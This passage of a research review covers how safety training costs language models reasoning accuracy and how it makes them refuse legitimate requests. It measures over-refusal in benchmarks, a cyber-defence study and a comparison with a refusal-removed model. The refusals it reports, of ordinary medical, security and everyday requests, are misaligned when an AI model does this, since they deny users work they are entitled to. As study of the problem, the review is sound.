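
Another of Lee and colleagues' results counts against the idea that unfamiliar text causes the damage. They measured how unfamiliar each dataset was to Qwen3-1.7B using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step. STAR-1's perplexity was 7.35, against 1.55 for the model's own text, so training on STAR-1 should have done much more damage. But the model's accuracy was 64.9% before training, 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on its own text.

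Safety training can still weaken a model's reasoning when the model wrote the training text itself. When *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* repeated the *ThinkSafe* recipe with full fine-tuning, the average accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B on mathematics, science and coding fell from 51.7% to 44.3%, though the loss at 8 billion parameters was under one point. The paper attributes the loss to training on a fixed set of finished answers. The choice between complying and refusing mostly happens within about the first ten tokens, but ordinary fine-tuning gives every token in a long answer the same weight, so most of the training has little to do with that choice.

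In its alternative, the model generates a fresh answer at each training step. A frozen copy of the model, which is also given an instruction to be safe, assigns probabilities to every token of that answer, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's. Where the two sets of probabilities already agree, training changes almost nothing. With this method, Qwen3-0.6B kept 48.0%, and Qwen3-8B rose from 84.0% to 86.6%.

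### SAVeR²

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, train on harmful prompts and reasoning problems together. They also define the safety tax precisely. Let $J_r(\theta)$ be a model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, with $\theta_0$ its parameters before harmlessness training and $\theta$ its parameters afterwards. The tax is

$$T_r = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

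so a model that falls from 65% to 60% has a tax of 5 points, and one that improves has a tax of zero. The definition has the virtue of comparing a model with its own earlier self. It also depends on which problems go into the average, because a gain in mathematics can hide a loss in coding.

Training has three stages. First, in a short warm-up, the researchers fine-tune the model on 100 harmful prompts paired with a stronger model's answers, which assess the request, explain the danger, refuse and suggest a safe alternative. Next, they select prompts of moderate difficulty by sampling several responses to each candidate and dropping prompts the model already handles easily, since it has nothing left to learn from them. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning on a mixture of harmful prompts and problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects.

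For harmful prompts, GPT-4o grades each response on four things, and the reward is their sum:

- whether the working explicitly assesses the safety of the request
- whether the working and the answer are both free of harmful content
- whether the answer agrees with the safety assessment in the working
- whether the answer offers useful, safe advice along with the refusal

Reasoning problems have their own reward signals, such as whether the final number is correct or a program passes its tests. When a safety update would lower the reasoning score, the method removes the conflicting part of the update, much as *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* did for helpfulness and truthfulness. Sun and colleagues prove that this prevents any first-order loss of reasoning, but the proof does not rule out a loss that accumulates over many finite steps.

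They tested three DeepSeek distillations on a set of safety measures and on five benchmarks of mathematics, coding and knowledge:

| Model size | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 94.3 | 73.4% | 73.8% |

The paper lists the 14-billion-parameter model's starting safety score as 65.8, but its separate scores average 60.8. The paper also reports training the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. After training, the model's reasoning correctly identified the risks in 73% of responses, up from 38%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The main comparison gives no mathematics or coding scores for that model.

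By the paper's own definition, the 7-billion-parameter model had a tax of 0.7 points, so the claim to have eliminated the tax is slightly too strong. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell further, from 39.8% to 33.7%. These losses are still much smaller than those in *Safety Tax*. The starting models and the gentler training may explain much of the difference, because the rival methods also did reasonably well. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety reward lowered the 7-billion model's score by under 4 points. STAR-1 lowered it by 4, compared with 17 in the rewriting experiments on a different 7-billion model.

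Removing conflicting updates made little measurable difference. Without this step, the 7-billion-parameter model solved about 12 fewer of 500 mathematics problems and two fewer of 166 coding problems.

A more serious problem is that the model that kept its reasoning ability refuses far too many harmless requests. Sun and colleagues trained one version with added harmless prompts to discourage false refusals and one without. The harm scores in the main results match the version without them, which wrongly refused an average of 48% of safe prompts written to sound dangerous, up from 5% before training. Training with the added prompts lowered this to 22%, but the paper's main comparisons don't include reasoning scores for that version.

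### Would a model's own revisions do less damage?

Critique-and-revision training can use the model's own text, which should be closer to its natural style than refusals from another source. If distribution shift causes much of the loss in reasoning, training on these revisions should weaken reasoning less than training on those refusals. The experiments above don't test this hypothesis, because none fine-tuned a reasoning model on its own critiqued and revised answers and compared the loss with that from other safety data. Xie and colleagues came closest, but their model paraphrased refusals from another source and never criticised a draft. QA-LIGN's gains in school mathematics don't test the hypothesis either, since its starting model wasn't a reasoning model.

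Having a model write its own refusals may not be enough to preserve its accuracy if the training examples leave out its reasoning. When Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from self-written refusals but kept it in the answers to harmless prompts, the accuracy of their 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 67.6% to 64.1%, and the model became less safe. Constitutional AI left the critiques out of its training examples, which made sense in 2022 for models that answered immediately. A reasoning model would probably need revised reasoning along with its revised answers. Bell and colleagues already keep the critiques in their training examples.

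The second is about what the model could see when it wrote its training answers. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on two sets of 800 correct mathematics answers that it had written itself. It wrote one set unaided, and training on those answers lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 54.8% to 51.0%. It wrote the other set after seeing a correct solution. Those answers were short and confident, with about 9 expressions of doubt each, compared with about 180 in the unaided answers. Training on them taught the model to write as if it already knew the answer, and its accuracy fell to 20.2%.

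A revision also draws on a critique and the principle behind it, which the model won't have later. It is unknown whether this does similar harm. A critique of a harmful reply doesn't show how to solve an equation, but a model trained on polished final answers could learn to skip the doubting and checking that its mathematics depends on. Developers could test this with little compute by fine-tuning one reasoning model on refusals from another source, on its own direct refusals and on its own revisions, with the same prompts and settings. They could then count its correct answers and how often it writes "wait".

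## Whether safer models refuse more legitimate requests

If the word "kill" appears mostly in dangerous requests during training, a model can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of danger. Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting, and they found many cases of it in Llama 2. The model warned a user who wanted a can of coke about illegal substances. It told another user, who wanted to kill time at an airport, that it couldn't suggest harmful activities, and then it listed some legal ones.

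Greater capability didn't prevent false refusals. Llama 2 was ten times the size of a Mistral model that fully refused only 2 of the 250 safe prompts, though the Mistral model also answered most of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 refused nearly every unsafe prompt and fully refused only 16 of the safe ones. So even in 2023, a model could be almost as safe as Llama 2 with far fewer false refusals.

### Why benchmark scores hold up

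A model's benchmark score can fall only slightly even when the model refuses many requests from some users. If 2% of the questions on a benchmark sound alarming and a model refuses half of them, its score falls by at most one percentage point, but someone who asks only such questions at work loses half of the answers. Benchmarks include medical and legal questions, but these are usually multiple choice, so the model only has to pick a letter. A nurse who asks how much of a sedative would stop a patient's breathing needs the number, and a defence lawyer may need a full account of how a fraud works.

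Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, is an extreme case. When its safety filters detect a risky subject, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of tasks in its general index, while another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. These numbers are compatible because most people don't ask about biology or cybersecurity. A biologist would still find the model close to useless for work, or at least no better than its predecessor.

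### How over-refusal tests are built

Röttger and colleagues wrote the XSTest prompts by hand, with 25 safe prompts for each of ten ways a safe request can resemble an unsafe one, such as using a word with two meanings, describing violence in a video game, or asking for private facts about a fictional character. They made small edits to the safe prompts to produce the unsafe ones. The researchers admit that some of the ten kinds are contrived. People do ask how to kill a Python process, but few ask for James Bond's social security number, and almost all of GPT-4's false refusals were of requests for private facts about fictional characters. The researchers also warn that a good score is only weak evidence that a model avoids false refusals, since the prompts are single English questions and a model may fail on longer or less tidy ones.

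*OR-Bench* automates the writing:

1. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few restrictions, writes 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy.
2. The same model rewrites each request as five harmless ones that other models are likely to refuse.
3. Three other models vote on whether each rewrite is harmless, and a majority is enough to keep it.
4. If they vote against a rewrite, a small model with no safety moderation answers it. The rewrite gets in after all if the judges find that answer harmless.

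This produced 80,000 prompts. The last step can let harmful prompts through, because a small model may give a harmless answer to a harmful request just by answering badly. The benchmark's own estimate puts about 1.8% of the accepted prompts in this category, so the correct refusal rate is slightly above zero.

As with XSTest, these refusal rates don't apply to ordinary use. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the 80,000 test prompts, but models refuse very few prompts in a random sample of natural ones, because few of those are near the border between safe and unsafe. If 1% of the prompts a model receives resemble the test, and it refuses 30% of those and no others, its overall false refusal rate is 0.3%.

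The benchmark's hard set is even more strongly selected. It contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models had refused, so some of those models were guaranteed a high refusal rate on it. A model released later may look better partly because its refusals were not used to choose the prompts.

Across 32 models, the ones that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical). This is strong evidence that most developers in 2024 were making models safer in ways that also made them refuse more harmless prompts, but it doesn't show that this trade-off was unavoidable. Newer models generally refused fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors, although later versions of GPT-3.5 also became less safe. Larger models were not reliably better at refusing harmful prompts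 while answering harmless ones.

Refusals are hard to count accurately. When Röttger and colleagues searched GPT-4's replies for stock refusal phrases, they classed 13.2% of its replies to safe prompts as refusals. Human readers put the figure at 8.4%, including partial refusals. The search had counted a reply about disposing of a dead hamster, for example, because it began "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster".

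### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that people made while working at the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Of the three models studied, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of its requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. The overall refusal rate was 12.2%.

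Refusals were most common on the tasks where the students most needed help. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system harder to attack), 34.3% for analysing malicious software and zero for reading logs. Requests containing any of 11 words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition, the defending team or some other sign of authorisation, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned permission when a request sounded especially bad, so Campbell and colleagues had a model rewrite those requests to remove the authorisation and keep the technical task. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat claims of permission as a warning sign because attackers often make them up.

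The evidence for this is weaker than the headline suggests because the samples are small. The published percentages imply that only a little over a hundred requests mentioned authorisation, so the rewriting removed about ten refusals. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of permission, seems to come from five refusals in ten requests.

The method of counting refusals is a bigger problem. Campbell and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list that included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", both of which are likely to appear in a good explanation of a computer virus. In a check of 200 responses, the phrase list flagged 50% as refusals, while human readers flagged 35%. The researchers treat their rates as upper bounds and say the patterns still hold. But the error is probably largest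 for questions about malware and exploits, which would also exaggerate the differences between topics. The rewriting experiment is less affected because the technical task stayed the same.

Alarming words can't explain most of the refusals, since only about 36 of the 291, calculated from the percentages, came from requests containing a listed word. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole request predicted refusals far better than one that used only the listed words and claims of authorisation. These models seem to have avoided anything close to hacking, which is a broader fault than overreacting to particular words.

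Some of the requests were also hard to judge. Llama refused to help one student write a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, then helped after the request was rewritten without the mention of training a team. The student was entitled to the help, but neither version of the request proved it.

### One model with and without refusal

Different companies' models differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of refusal. *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares Google's Gemma 4 31B with a public version of the same model with its refusal behaviour removed. Both models tried to repair 59 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. Each request was worded in three ways: as an ordinary code review, as a review with explicit permission, and as a review in professional security vocabulary.

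| Result over 177 attempts | Refusal intact | Refusal removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a usable patch | 29.9% | 67.8% |
| Patch could be applied | 24.9% | 65.0% |
| Patched program compiled | 9.0% | 32.8% |
| Patch blocked the known attack | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Patch passed every test | 1.1% | 3.4% |

Most of the gap between the two versions comes from how the request was worded. The model with refusal intact gave usable patches for 32 of the 59 vulnerabilities when the wording was ordinary. For the same code and task, it gave 13 when the request mentioned permission and 8 when it used security vocabulary. The other version gave 40 with the ordinary wording and averaged 40 with the other two wordings. This is better evidence that a claim of authorisation can backfire than the competition study provides, and it comes from a much newer model.

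When requests used ordinary wording, the model that could still refuse did at least as well as the other version. It produced two fully successful Java repairs to the other version's one, six Python repairs to five, and seven C and C++ repairs to four. Those counts are too small to rank the two versions, but they suggest that the model could still repair the code and that security wording led it to refuse.

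Refusal made much less difference to diagnosis. When asked whether code was vulnerable, both versions of Gemma gave usable answers about 97% of the time, and their accuracy differed by no more than about a percentage point. In a similar pair of Qwen models, the version without refusal named the vulnerable line first more often (7.0% against 4.1%), though both rates were low.

Unusable answers include badly formatted patches as well as refusals. Both versions went through the same original harmlessness training, so the gap between them reflects refusal behaviour and any side effects of removing it, rather than all the effects of that training. Li and colleagues measured usefulness only to defenders, so their results don't show how much harm the refusals prevented.

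### How training data changes the rate

Fine-tuning a model only on harmful prompts can make it refuse ordinary questions. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on safe replies to harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language. People had corrected 3,000 of the translated examples (the "gold" data), and another 7,000 were raw machine translations. The researchers then tested the model on 500 harmful prompts and 200 ordinary questions.

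| Training | False refusals | Helpfulness score | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning, gold only | 40.5% | 18.0% | 23.8% |
| Fine-tuning, all data | 24.5% | 26.0% | 35.0% |
| Fine-tuning then DPO, gold only | 11.0% | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuning then DPO, all data | 11.0% | 23.5% | 3.6% |

Every version, including the untrained one, scored 100% for refusing harmful prompts. On these numbers, DPO appears to solve the problem of false refusals, since it cut them from 40.5% to 11% without lowering that score.

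The fall to 11% is poor evidence that preference learning teaches a model when to refuse, because the sample replies suggest that DPO undid most of what fine-tuning had taught. When a user asked how to steal candles from a shop, the models trained with DPO rambled about the shop and never refused. The judge counted this as safe because it contained nothing harmful. When a user asked about a Hausa food, the same models answered in Chinese, and the judge counted this as a false refusal. The untrained model did much the same in both cases.

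Fine-tuning on gold data alone raised false refusals to about four times their original rate, and the model even refused to name the emir of Kano. Adding the rougher, more varied examples brought the rate down to 24.5%. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of wording, though the extra training that came with the larger dataset may also have contributed.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the wording of safety examples much more carefully. They fine-tuned four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. A typical safety answer begins with a stock line such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and goes on to explain the danger. The researchers kept the requests the same and varied the answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

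| Safety answers used in training | Safe XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench prompts answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Explanation, then stock refusal | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

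Leaving out one sentence nearly doubled the share of safe prompts that the model answered. The model became only slightly less safe, though the rise in harmful answers from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct may matter to a developer who cares about rare failures. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern, including the small rise in harmful answers. Average scores on six capability benchmarks changed by no more than about one point for both models, so ordinary benchmark results would not have shown the difference.

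Training on stock refusals probably leads a model to refuse more legitimate requests because it can rely on alarming words. If every safety answer opens with the same words, the model only needs to learn when to produce that opening, and an alarming word is the easiest cue. To open with the particular danger of forging banknotes, it has to take in more of the request. Measurements of the trained models fit this account. The version trained on stock refusals gave its first word a higher probability, and removing a single risky word from a prompt affected it more.

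Kim and Kim also tried replacing the refusal with "Thank you for asking!" at the start of every explanation. The model answered only 44% of the safe prompts, so a fixed opening reduces compliance even when it contains no refusal. Using 15 different refusals instead of one raised compliance to 55%, still well short of 71%. When they added the stock line only to answers to requests containing "shoot", compliance with harmless questions about shooting fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with questions about drugs and killing barely changed.

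This supports the old argument that a model should explain its objections. It fits Anthropic's claim that its 2022 model was almost never evasive, and it may help to explain QA-LIGN's low false refusal rates. But Kim and Kim edited existing answers rather than having a model criticise its own drafts, so a developer could get the same benefit by deleting the stock line from an ordinary safety dataset, which takes far less work than a round of critique and revision.

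### What developers report about current models

The companies' own reports suggest that false refusals are now uncommon in many areas, but these reports give little basis for comparing training methods. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and is also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add judgemental caveats. OpenAI shows this improvement on a chart but doesn't state a false refusal rate in the text. Its main safety tests use difficult cases that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

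Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model and also responds harmlessly to harmful requests at a high rate. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests about sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. That could be a small shift along the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness, with the model refusing fewer requests of both kinds.

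The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 percentage points from the previous version. The card doesn't give the starting rate, which matters because the same rise would nearly double a rate of 1% but barely change a rate of 20%. Violations of Google's text safety policies also rose, by 1.17 points. The model therefore got slightly worse on both measures, although Google DeepMind expects some variation in these tests and found most of the flagged cases to be false alarms or minor.

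The refusals a user sees also depend on more than training. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has separate classifiers on top, so its users can get refusals that Mythos users never see. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of misuse. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse more when the system flags a user as high risk, so the same model can have different false refusal rates for different users.

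Developers can loosen these controls for legitimate work. Opus 5's safeguards let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders often need to do, but still block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic says is more often used for attacks. Loosening the controls this way could help a security team considerably without changing the model's training.

None of these reports compares two versions of a model that differ only in their harmlessness training, so they can't show whether critique and revision, preference learning or better filters produced the low rates.

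### Weighing the two errors

Even a small rise in false refusals can affect many people, because legitimate requests far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. New training cuts the share of harmful requests it answers from 20% to 5%, and raises the share of legitimate requests it refuses from 0.5% to 1%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
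| Harmful requests answered | 200 | 50 | −150 |
| Legitimate requests refused | 4,995 | 9,990 | +4,995 |

The training prevents 150 harmful answers and adds 4,995 false refusals, or about 33 for each harmful answer prevented. Let $H$ be the average damage from one of those harmful answers and $R$ the average cost of one added refusal. The change is worthwhile if

$$150H > 4{,}995R, \quad\text{or}\quad H > 33.3R$$

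If the 150 prevented answers would have been insulting jokes, and the refusals kept people from getting useful medical advice, the training made things worse. If one of the 150 would have helped somebody poison a water supply, and most of the refused users just reworded their question, the training was worthwhile. Averages are misleading here because a single disaster can outweigh everything else in the table. $H$ should also count only the extra damage that the model's answer makes possible, which may be small if the same instructions are easy to find elsewhere.

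Röttger and colleagues think some false refusals are acceptable in exchange for a large gain in safety, because a refusal "does not obviously cause harm itself". That seems right when a model refuses to answer a question about James Bond's social security number, but it is less convincing when a model refuses to help a hospital's security team during an attack, particularly since, as Campbell and colleagues point out, the attackers may be using a model that refuses nothing.

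The effect of the extra refusals also depends on who gets them. Spread evenly over a million requests, 4,995 extra refusals would be a minor nuisance. But if they all fell on 10,000 legitimate questions about computer security, the model would newly refuse about half of those questions, while the overall refusal rate would still be 1%.

The trade-off also depends on the proportion of requests that are harmful. If 1% were harmful instead of 0.1%, the same training would prevent 1,500 harmful answers and add 4,950 false refusals, or 3.3 false refusals for each harmful answer prevented. A developer could therefore reasonably accept more false refusals on subjects that attract many malicious users, or for accounts with a record of misuse, than in everyday conversation.
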